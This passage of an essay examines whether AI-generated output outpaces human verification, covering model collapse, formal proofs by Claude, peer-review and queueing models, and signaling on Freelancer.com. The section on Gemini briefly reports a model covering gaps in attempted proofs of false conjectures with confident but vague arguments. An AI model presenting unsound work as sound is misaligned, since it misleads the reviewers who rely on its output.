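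The test of factual accuracy was also weak. An AI model extracted up to five claims from each page, and 50 people then checked claims from five articles each. They therefore covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With only 33 months to compare, a correlation has to reach about a third to be statistically significant, and having so few articles per month makes a real effect harder to detect. The test also counted a claim as an error only if checkers could show it was false. This excluded invented details that nobody could confirm or refute, which may be the kind of error a hurried writer gets from a chatbot. The result is evidence against a sharp rise in plain falsehoods, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

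A monthly correlation cannot establish that one thing caused another. This is a serious problem here because the share of AI text rose through almost the whole period, so anything else that drifted in one direction between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it, including changes in the kinds of site that people started or that the archive collected.

Comparing AI pages directly with human ones avoids part of this problem. Positive tone, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 on AI pages and 0.34 on the others. If both averages stayed fixed while AI pages went from none to 35% of the total, the overall average would rise from 0.34 to about 0.47. But AI pages may also be more positive because of their purpose. Commercial writing was cheerful long before ChatGPT, and He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of mostly machine-written sites, compared with 60% of others.

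AI pages were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than human pages were, but both scores were low, at 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages on a scale where identical texts score 1. Two random pages of either kind have almost nothing in common. The web has become somewhat blander on these measures, but this falls well short of lasting damage across a society.

### When the output becomes training data

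The web is also the largest source of text for training language models, so machine-written pages published today may be used to train later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a process called model collapse, in which each model is trained on the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first, and later models produce a narrower and increasingly distorted version of the original data.

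A bell curve is enough to show the basic mechanism. Start with a curve whose variance, a measure of its spread, is 1. Draw 100 random numbers from it and fit a new curve to them, using their average as its centre and their average squared distance from that centre as its variance. Then discard the numbers, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. Any set of numbers lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so each fitted curve is on average a little too narrow. The expected variance shrinks by 1% per round:

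expected variance after n rounds = (1 − 1/100)^n.

After 100 rounds this is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so only about 37% of the original variance remains.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still converges to zero with probability one. The average stays at 1 only because the variance becomes extremely large in rare runs.

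Rare facts vanish in a similar way. If one page in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, a random sample of 100 pages has a 90% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample that omits the disease would never mention it, and neither would any model trained only on that model's output.

The team also tried this with a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

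### Adding data instead of replacing it

The bell curve collapses because each round throws away the previous data. On the web, old pages mostly stay up as new ones arrive. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two situations in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models on simple children's stories, with each model writing new stories to train the next. The models got steadily worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as before or better when the team added the new stories to the old ones. Models of molecules behaved similarly. Models that generated pictures of faces still got worse when the data accumulated, though much more slowly, and their pictures lost details such as glasses.

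The team also gave a proof for a simple case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so 100 rounds add 100 units. With accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data, and the error it adds falls as 1/i². The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many rounds follow. The original data matter here as well as the growing quantity. If the training set grows but consists entirely of the latest model's output, the error keeps rising, though slowly.

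Later work mostly supports the distinction but narrows where it applies. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the earlier result for straight-line models, which dealt with averages, by proving that collapse is certain with replacement and almost surely avoided with accumulation. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation is safe only under certain mathematical conditions, which Barzilai and Shamir set out in 2025. The supply of fresh human data also matters. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that even when image-style generators receive some new real data every round, errors build up if real data make up only 10% of the mix.

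*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) goes further and states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because the two papers define collapse differently. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, it means error that grows without limit, while in the review it means any decline in performance as synthetic data build up. A model trained on machine text can be permanently slightly worse without its error growing indefinitely.

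As of 2026, machine text seems to be adding to the human text on the web more than replacing it. Most readable pages still show no sign of AI, and developers can go back to archives from before 2022. They also choose what to train on, and Dolezal and colleagues expect the later stages of training to avoid the problem because they mostly use data made for the purpose. AI systems became far more capable while machine text spread across the web, so there is no sign of a general collapse. A gradual loss of rare knowledge is harder to rule out, because it would barely affect average performance.

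Keeping human text separate from machine-written text takes a lot of checking. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that studies of model collapse describe how it unfolds but don't give developers a way to judge an unlabelled collection of text. The cheap detectors miss text from the newest models. He and Govindan paid about $100 to run the commercial detector on 1,320 pages, or roughly 7.6 cents a page. At that price, checking the 1.6 billion readable pages in an average crawl would cost about $120 million. A large developer could presumably negotiate a discount or build its own detector, but a university group could not easily do either. Text from before 2022 doesn't need checking, but it doesn't cover anything that has happened since.

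## Why checking falls behind production

Checking whether a page is right usually takes far longer than using a detector to estimate who wrote it. The argument's second premise, that people's capacity for this checking does not rise with the volume of output, is true of some kinds of material but clearly false of others.

### Brandolini's law

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this Brandolini's law, although he hadn't measured anything. If the ratio is ten, a community needs ten hours of checking for every hour its members spend making careless claims. If AI lets them make 20 times as many claims in that hour, the community needs 200 hours, even though each claim is no harder to refute.

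Checking a claim tends to take much more work than writing it when the evidence lies outside the text. A writer can state in one sentence that a drug doubled survival among 40 patients. To check this, someone has to obtain the patients' records or run another trial. A lawyer can write in one line that an old case supports a client, but the other side has to find the case, read it and work out whether it applies, and two competent judges may still disagree about that.

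Errors are also hard to find in work that is mostly sound. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers used Google's Gemini on open problems in computer science, economics and physics. The model occasionally flipped an inequality sign or dropped a condition. When asked to prove a false conjecture, it often covered the gaps with confident but vague arguments. One wrong symbol can invalidate pages of otherwise correct algebra, so the checker has to read every page. Woodruff and colleagues expect the bottleneck in science to move from producing ideas to verifying them.

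Some claims, though, take less work to check than to produce. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions, but confirming that it equals 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Computer programs fall in between. Many come with a test suite, a collection of inputs with known correct outputs, which a computer can run in minutes. But passing the tests shows only that the program works on the inputs the test writers thought of.

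The hours a check takes can understate the effort needed to verify a result, because some checks settle very little. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) adjusts for this by dividing the hours by the check's decisiveness, a number between 0 and 1. Checking a mathematical proof may take an expert months, but it settles the matter, so its decisiveness is close to 1. Rerunning a simulation may take only three hours, but if the simulator is a poor copy of the real system and the decisiveness is 0.1, the adjusted time is 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 hours.

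Brandolini's law matters less to people who can ignore a claim, such as readers of a web page, than to institutions that have to answer it, such as a court that receives a filing.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The most favourable case for checking comes from software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

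The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that cause a crash. This testing cannot show that a program will never crash, because nobody can try every possible input, whereas a proof can cover them all.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, a computer checks each step, so nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the checking program is small and itself verified, and that it rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. The AI's mistakes therefore waste computing time but not a human reviewer's time. This reverses Brandolini's ratio, since a proof takes a great deal of work to produce and little to check.

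AI can also convert older work into this form. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) notes that the first proof of that theorem, by Andrew Wiles in 1995, ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Claude wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem says only that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2, so a mathematician can quite easily see whether the computer checked the right statement. It is much harder to tell whether a computer checked the right statement about a software library.

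### Whether anyone proved the right thing

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system running on a RISC-V processor.

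This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it doesn't show that a library does its job. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy the same theorem. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these libraries still has to decide whether the proved property is the one they need and whether their use falls within the limits.

The programmer Alperen Keles argues that proofs need no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the checking software do. Anthropic's approach removes the need to trust the compiler, because its proofs concern the compiled program that the processor runs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), he points out that two celebrated verified programs, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating system kernel, had bugs even after extensive peer review. He guesses that AI has multiplied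 the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. If he is even roughly right, the few specialists who used to examine such claims can't give each one the same attention.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how a valid proof can guarantee very little. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 can be proved to meet that specification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

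In one system, an earlier Claude model wrote a specification, a program and a proof that the program met the specification. Of the programs that came with an accepted proof, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% failed on another. The most likely reason is that the specifications left something out, although faulty tests could explain some failures. The benchmarks consist of simple programming exercises, whose requirements should be easier to write down than those of commercial software.

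Vempaty and colleagues also reran another team's method with the same model. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs included any statement of what the result had to be. The instructions didn't require one, so the omission wasn't the model's error. Still, a buyer who saw only the acceptance rate would badly overestimate what the check guaranteed.

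Even with these gaps, formal proof greatly reduces the work of checking. A specification is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person who reads it carefully can use millions of lines that nobody reads. The second premise is therefore weak wherever people can state precisely what they want.

Easy checking may also attract more output. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted entries in the mathematics section of arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. There were 33.5% more entries from January to August 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, and 11.9% more than the team predicted from trends in other fields. They suggest that AI had become reliable enough for routine use in research that people can check. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.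 A paper in ordinary mathematical prose still needs a human reader, even if its author could have written the proof in Lean.

### Queues near capacity

When checking does need a person, trouble starts before the volume reaches capacity. Suppose an office can check 100 items a week, and the items arrive at random. The simplest model in queueing theory, M/M/1, has a single checker who takes the items in order and spends a varying amount of time on each. An item's average time in the system, from its arrival to the end of its check, is

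average time = 1 ÷ (100 − arrivals per week) weeks.

With 80 arrivals a week, this is 0.05 weeks, or two hours of a 40-hour week. With 95 arrivals it is 0.2 weeks, or one working day, and with 99 it is a whole week. The 15 extra items between 80 and 95 add six hours of delay, and the next four add 32 hours. The average check takes 24 minutes in every case.

The delay comes from bunching. An office can't use idle time from a quiet morning to check items that arrive in a busy afternoon, and the closer it is to capacity, the less idle time it has to clear a backlog. If items arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly 24 minutes, no queue would form below 100 items a week.

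If an office can check 100 items a week but receives 110, its backlog grows by about 10 items a week and never levels off. After a year the backlog reaches 520, and a new item waits more than five weeks. Even a temporary surge causes delays that outlast it. If an office that normally receives 95 items a week gets 110 a week for ten weeks, it builds up a backlog of about 100. Once arrivals return to 95, it can clear only five backlogged items a week, so it needs another 20 weeks to catch up.

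The formula gives long-run averages. An office that moved from 80 arrivals to 99 would take years to approach the one-week figure, so a manager could run it very close to capacity for some time before noticing how fragile it was.

Few institutions let a backlog grow forever, because they can limit it by spending less time on each item. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application once they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the average patent they grant is less likely to be valid. An overloaded office can keep its waiting times normal while its decisions get worse, so a short queue is poor evidence that an institution is coping.

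### When scores stop tracking quality

You and colleagues model an institution that responds to overload by checking only some of what it receives. They have scientific peer review in mind. The venue receives R claims in a given period, each needs C hours of effective checking, and reviewers have B hours available. Verification pressure, which they write as Λ, is then

Λ = R × C ÷ B.

They assume that reviewers check as many claims as they have time for and choose them at random. The share they check is

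q = min(1, 1/Λ).

A full check reveals a paper's true quality. Otherwise, reviewers rely on a quick judgement, which equals the true quality plus an error. The last ingredient is r, the variance of those errors divided by the variance of true quality. If papers differ a lot in quality and quick judgements are fairly accurate, r is small. It grows when a field matures and real improvements become small, or when authors get better at making weak papers look strong. The correlation between scores and true quality is

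ρ = (1 + (1 − q)² × r)^(−1/2).

Take a pressure of 3 and r = 4. Reviewers check a third of the papers, so (1 − q)² = 4/9, and

ρ = (1 + 16/9)^(−1/2) = (25/9)^(−1/2) = 0.6.

True quality then accounts for only 36% of the variation in scores.

This formula doesn't quite match the authors' description. They write that reviewers either check a paper or judge it quickly, but the formula gives every paper a weighted average of the two scores. Averaging shrinks each score's error to two-thirds of its size, and so its variance to 4/9. If instead two-thirds of the papers have the full error and the rest have none, the error variance across all papers falls only to 2/3. The factor should then be (1 − q), which gives a correlation of (1 + 8/3)^(−1/2), or about 0.52, compared with 0.45 with no checking.

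With r = 4, the two versions compare as follows.

| Verification pressure | Share checked | Correlation if every score is an average | Correlation if each paper is scored one way or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The correction matters most just above a pressure of 1. At a venue that still checks two-thirds of its papers, scores already track quality much less closely. Beyond a pressure of 3, more volume makes little difference because quick judgements already dominate.

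Both versions assume that a full check is always right, which makes the starting point too good. They also assume that reviewers choose what to check at random, which probably makes the decline too steep. Editors can send the most doubtful papers for closer examination, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The paper proposes ways to measure pressure and r at real venues but doesn't estimate either, so the table can't show where an actual journal stands.

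### When honest effort stops paying

You and colleagues also ask how authors respond. In their model, an author divides one unit of effort between making a paper true and making it look good. The share e that goes into truth earns f(e), a return that grows more slowly as e rises. The rest goes into appearance and pays off only when reviewers judge the paper quickly, so its return is (1 − q) × γ for each unit of effort. The number γ measures how well appearance works on a reviewer who hasn't checked. The author puts no effort into truth when

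(1 − q) × γ ≥ f′(0),

where f′(0) is the return on the very first bit of truthful effort. Once polish earns at least that much, truth is never the better investment.

For example, let f(e) = 2e − e², so the first bit of truthful effort earns 2 per unit and later effort earns less. With a pressure of 3 and γ = 1.5, effort spent on appearance earns 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 per unit, so the author puts half the effort into truth. If AI writing tools raise γ to 3, effort spent on appearance earns 2 per unit and truthful effort drops to zero.

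The condition doesn't depend on the current accuracy of a venue's scores. A journal with a high reputation may just have faced little verification pressure in the past, and within the model its reputation gives authors no reason to keep working on truth once that pressure rises. In practice, authors also care about being right and fear being caught later, but the model leaves out both motives unless f includes them.

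Greater volume alone cannot cause collapse, although You et al. conclude that collapse becomes "a mathematical inevitability" if reviewing capacity stays fixed while claims and mimicry grow exponentially. In the example with γ = 1.5, the author still spends a quarter of their effort on truth even when volume is unlimited and reviewers check almost nothing. Truthful effort disappears only if AI also makes effort spent on polish at least as rewarding as the first bit of effort spent on truth. AI may well do that, since it writes convincing text with little effort, but the collapse would then depend on the quality of AI's output as much as its quantity.

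The assumption that checking capacity is fixed is also too strong. Claude's proofs greatly increased capacity for one kind of software checking, and *Clarkesworld* increased its own through Neil Clarke's program and his extra hours. Even You and colleagues want AI to expand capacity by rerunning code and testing claims. The model doesn't rule out machine reviewers doing this outside mathematics and software, though whether they can is a separate question.

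Capacity doesn't have to stay fixed to fall behind, though. Naito supposes that the work required grows by a constant percentage each year, while capacity grows by a constant amount. The work must eventually exceed capacity, however large the initial margin. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise constant capacity delays that point by only

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

Even a permanent 95% cut in the work required delays the point at which checking falls behind by only 11.4 years. But checking never falls behind if its capacity grows at least as fast, in percentage terms, as the work. The second premise therefore depends on which of the two grows faster.

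According to Nee and colleagues, researchers submitted 26.8% more papers to arXiv in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If that growth continued, submissions would double about every three years, and so would the time needed to check them if each paper took as long as before. No journal could plausibly hire and train enough expert reviewers to keep up. It would need tools that doubled each reviewer's productivity every three years, or it would have to check less. But one unusually strong year doesn't establish a trend, and the growth may slow.

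### Good work that nobody reads

Overload can do harm even if reviewers never accept anything bad. Suppose a prize jury receives 25 entries, 20 of them good, and has time to read 50. It reads them all and finds all 20. The next year it receives 500 entries, again with 20 good ones, and reads 50 at random. The number of good entries it can expect to find is

50 × 20 ÷ 500 = 2.

There is also about a 12% chance that the jury finds no good entries. It judges every entry it reads correctly, but the volume of submissions keeps it from reading 90% of the good ones. Anyone who inspected the winners would find nothing wrong, because the good entries that were lost were never opened.

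The result depends on the jury choosing at random. Suppose it first skims every entry, and the skim removes 90% of the bad ones but also 10% of the good ones. That leaves 18 good entries and 48 bad ones. If the jury then reads 50 of these 66, it can expect to find 13 or 14 good entries. Skimming therefore recovers most of the loss, but only while bad work looks different from good work at a glance. If AI makes the two look alike, the jury is again choosing at random.

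### Verification as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu extend the problem to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. As the gap widens, AI can do more work that people cannot afford to check.

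The costs of automation and verification divide work into four zones. Where both are cheap, companies can use AI safely on a large scale. Where automation is cheap but verification is too expensive, they face what the paper calls runaway risk. In the third zone, which includes skilled crafts, work is hard to automate but people can still judge it. In the fourth, work is hard both to automate and to verify.

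This helps explain why the first AI products to succeed were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, whose results a user can judge in seconds. Longer tasks are harder to judge, but Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies to deploy AI for them anyway. A company that skips the checking keeps the savings, while its customers or the public bear much of the risk. Measured output can then rise even as the useful part of it shrinks.

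They also warn against using AI to check AI. If the checker and the writer share blind spots, the checker's approval raises confidence without adding much evidence. Formal proof avoids this problem because the program that checks the steps follows fixed logical rules. But an AI that judges whether the specification is right could still share the writer's blind spots.

The paper by Catalini and colleagues is theoretical, and its gloomier predictions depend on the cost of verification staying tied to human time. Anthropic's proofs, which came eight months later, show that this cost can fall steeply for some tasks. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this. They expect better monitoring tools to let experts supervise more work, and companies to sell guarantees that make the supplier pay when a result is wrong.

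Buyers who only need to know the average quality can also avoid checking every item. Suppose a company buys 10,000 machine-written product descriptions, checks 100 chosen at random and finds no errors. It can be about 95% sure that the error rate is below 3%, which may be good enough. But up to 300 descriptions could still be wrong, and the sample doesn't reveal which ones. Sampling helps much less when an editor is choosing papers or a judge is deciding cases, because they need to assess each one.

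### People who review AI output at work

Naito distinguishes three tasks in reviewing AI output. The reviewer first works out what kind of statement each passage is, because factual reports and opinions must be judged by different standards. The reviewer then judges the passage and acts on the result, perhaps by changing a treatment plan or writing a reasoned rejection. Better AI mainly reduces the effort of judging. It can increase the work that follows, because each additional correct bug report means another bug that somebody has to fix.

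Accuracy can make judging less reliable too. According to the research Naito cites, reviewers check less when errors are rare, and they miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Explanations from the AI have often failed to correct this excessive trust. A simple calculation shows the effect:

errors missed = items × error rate × share of errors missed.

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 human-written reports with an error rate of 5% and misses a fifth of the errors. It catches 40 and misses 10. AI then raises the number of reports to 10,000 and cuts the error rate to 1%, but the reviewers relax and miss half of the errors. They now catch 50 and miss 50. Five times as many errors get through, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was. The manager, who hears only about the errors that reviewers catch, sees a rise from 40 to 50.

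These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much the volume grows. With 2,000 reports instead of 10,000, the team would miss 10 errors, as many as before, while producing twice as much useful work. Below 2,000 reports, it would miss fewer errors than before.

In field experiments in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants could not reliably tell which tasks the AI did well, so they trusted it on some that it got wrong. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot.

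In a 2025 study, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral found that AI assistance raised output per worker by 50% and improved the quality of the text, but also made the results much more alike. This similarity makes it harder for a reviewer to choose among them. For example, a manager comparing ten advertisements learns less if all ten are well written and make the same pitch.

Some work goes unreviewed because nobody knows it needs review. The management scholar Ethan Mollick describes employees who secretly use AI to produce more, while their managers think the employees did the work themselves. He notes that workplace performance measures rarely count careful checking. An employee who hands in twice as many reports looks better than a colleague who spends half the week checking theirs, at least until an error becomes expensive.

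Overload may also reduce the supply of future reviewers. People usually learn to spot errors by first doing the work themselves, and employers can now give much of that work to AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where companies used AI to replace tasks, while employment held steady or grew where AI helped people do them. It is too early to know whether this will leave a shortage of experts. Catalini and colleagues think practicing with AI simulations might train some people faster than entry-level jobs did.

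## What is lost when effort no longer signals quality

People who cannot check everything need a quick way to decide what deserves their time, and for many kinds of writing they have judged by the effort behind it. A cover letter that responds to the details of a job advertisement suggests that the applicant has read it and wants the job. The letter is a signal of quality or sincerity because it is harder to write for applicants who lack them. AI makes such letters easy for everyone to write. Employers then receive more letters, but they would learn less from each one even if the number stayed the same.

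### Spence's argument in numbers

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how costly signals work, using education as his example. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. If able people find studying easier, employers can use a degree to identify them even if the course taught them nothing useful, because less able people would not think getting one was worth the trouble.

Suppose a prize is worth 10 to every applicant, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 from a strong applicant's gain and 2 from a weak applicant's. Strong applicants apply if the organiser requires fewer than 10 units, and weak applicants apply if the organiser requires fewer than 5. If the requirement is 5 units, strong applicants still gain 5 by applying but weak applicants gain nothing, so only the strong ones apply. The organiser can therefore tell the two groups apart without assessing anyone's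 ability.

Now suppose AI cuts both costs tenfold, to 0.1 and 0.2. A weak applicant can meet the old requirement for 1, so everyone applies. To keep the weak applicants out, the organiser must now ask for

10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 units.

If the organiser raises the requirement from 5 units to 50, strong applicants still spend 5 in total, so they are no worse off, but the organiser has to read ten times as much from each of them. With 100 strong and 400 weak applicants, the organiser used to read 100 × 5 = 500 units, because only the strong applied. Keeping the old requirement now means reading 500 × 5 = 2,500 units without being able to tell who is strong. Raising it to 50 means reading 100 × 50 = 5,000 units. An entry fee would avoid this problem because it adds nothing to read.

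A written application signals quality because it takes strong applicants less effort than weak ones. If AI reduced that effort to the same low level for both groups, any requirement that deterred weak applicants would deter strong ones too. The signal therefore weakens most when AI helps the weakest applicants most.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a tool that wrote the proposal with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

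In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well proposals responded to the job post, giving no credit for tailoring if a worker had pasted in an old proposal almost unchanged. They measured effort as the time between opening the post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, workers spent about a minute and a half on a proposal on average, but employers could still learn something from it. Scoring one standard deviation higher on how tailored the proposal was improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. Workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a more tailored one, and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired.

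By the spring and summer of 2024, the same step up was worth only about $15, and a higher score no longer predicted a good result. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. The time a worker spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

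The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. An application's chance of success fell by 55%, which gives workers a reason to send more of them.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the tool's launch using more than 5 million cover letters, sent to over 100,000 web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. It finds no large jump in applications after the launch, perhaps because the platform limits how many each member can send. AI may therefore explain only part of the longer-term doubling.

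To isolate the tool's effect, the study compared workers whose membership included it with workers whose membership did not, before and after the launch. It measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, but having access to it raised tailoring by only 0.16, because many members rarely used it. Workers who had previously tailored their letters least gained the most, so the tool narrowed the differences the signal depended on.

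Access to the tool also seems to have raised the share of applications that led to a callback, a private conversation with the employer, by 5.2%. In their November 2026 revision, Cui and colleagues call this result only suggestive. It assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool, and it does not hold under plausible departures from that assumption.

It is much clearer that the signal lost value. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51.8%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. This result compares the whole market before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so writing done with other AI tools probably contributed too.

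The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, and by 36% even for letters written without it. Some of the workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but those who still wrote every letter themselves also got less credit for their work.

### Who gets hired without the signal

Employers found a partial substitute within months. Cui and colleagues found that a worker's record on Freelancer.com became 22% more strongly linked to callbacks. They found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs filled and completed. But Freelancer.com shows employers detailed reviews of past work, which first-time job seekers and college applicants don't have.

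Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability from their bids and effort, then simulated the same market with proposals that gave employers no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

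Part of the reason is that employers without the signal rely more on price. Able workers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better uses for their time, so they find it harder to compete on price. Workers who were both very able and expensive did worst, and employers hired them 24% less often. Reviews and other visible characteristics helped little, explaining only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. If that is right, the record that employers turned to in 2023 is a poor replacement for the lost signal.

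Wages fell by 5% and workers' overall gains from the market by 4%, but employers came out very slightly ahead because they paid less. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by only about 1%, so losing the signal mainly changed who got the work. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, but employers still gave them some weight in 2024.

Galdin and Silbert kept the number of applicants fixed, so none of this damage came from a flood of applications. It would remain even if volume returned to normal, whereas a harm caused by volume should disappear. But losing the signal does make flooding worse, because an employer who can't tell which proposals to read first needs more time to find a good one.

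### When reviewers have to read the signal

In Spence's example, an employer can look at the degree without marking the student's essays. Peer review is different because reviewers have to read whatever authors add to a paper to make it look more serious. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) shows how making research easier to produce can then leave science with less verified knowledge.

Peter Achim's model has three groups:

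- Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor doesn't. They choose the scope of their paper, meaning how much it attempts.
- The editor can see a paper's scope and announces in advance how closely reviewers will examine papers of each scope.
- Reviewers volunteer their time, and offer more of it when they expect an hour of reviewing to establish more.

Together they produce verified knowledge, which Achim defines as the expected scientific contribution that review establishes. Each researcher wants to maximize their own paper's verified knowledge minus the resources used to produce it.

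An hour of review establishes more when the work is strong, so the editor would like to examine strong papers more closely. But closer examination is also valuable to weak researchers, who can get it by submitting a paper of the same scope. They will stick to a less ambitious paper only if

extra benefit from the closer review ≤ extra cost of the larger scope.

As production becomes cheaper, the right-hand side shrinks, and the editor can restore the balance by raising the requirement or reducing the reward. In the prize example, the organiser could raise the requirement from 5 units to 50, or leave it at 5 and cut the prize from 10 to 1, since five units now cost a weak applicant only 5 × 0.2 = 1.

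The editor can demand a larger scope or cut the prize, but both responses waste reviewers' time. A larger scope gives reviewers more to read, and Achim proves that no finite supply of hours is enough to preserve a fixed advantage for strong papers this way indefinitely. If the editor cuts the prize, reviewers examine strong and weak papers more alike, which moves hours from strong work to weak work, where they yield less verified knowledge. Even if the editor combines the two responses as well as possible, past some level of technology, further reductions in the effort needed to produce a paper never increase the verified knowledge that a given number of hours yields, and may reduce it.

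If cheaper production reduces the knowledge that reviewers can verify per hour, they volunteer less time, which makes the loss larger. Suppose the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours spent, and verified knowledge rises with their square root. If cheaper production then reduces the knowledge gained from a fixed number of hours by 3%, reviewers cut their hours by about 2%, and the total loss of knowledge grows to about 4%.

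None of this happens if the editor can see the quality of the work. The editor can then give strong papers closer review, and weak researchers gain nothing by imitating them. Reducing the effort needed to produce papers only makes it easier for researchers to take part, so verified knowledge and reviewers' hours rise or stay the same. Both versions of the model fix the number of researchers, so the decline comes from the editor's lack of information and doesn't require a surge of new authors.

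The result is weaker than "bottleneck" may suggest, because verified knowledge can level off, for example once the editor treats all papers alike and there are no distinctions left to preserve. Achim proves a continuing decline only under extra conditions, chiefly that giving strong work a larger scope and a lighter review saves reviewers more time than doing the same for weak work. He doesn't estimate the threshold, so the model can't be used to determine whether any real journal has passed it.

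The model also assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but not easier to review. Better checking tools, or reliable information about quality before review begins, would increase the amount of verified knowledge, or at least not reduce it. The assumption already looks wrong for work that a computer can check, such as Claude's proofs about software. It is more plausible for field experiments whose data reviewers cannot collect again.

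Achim also points out that a loss of verified knowledge may not leave society worse off. For example, if the value of verified knowledge falls by 5 but researchers save 8 in production costs, society gains 3 overall. His model does not determine whether the overall effect is a gain or a loss.

### Fifty kinds of lost friction

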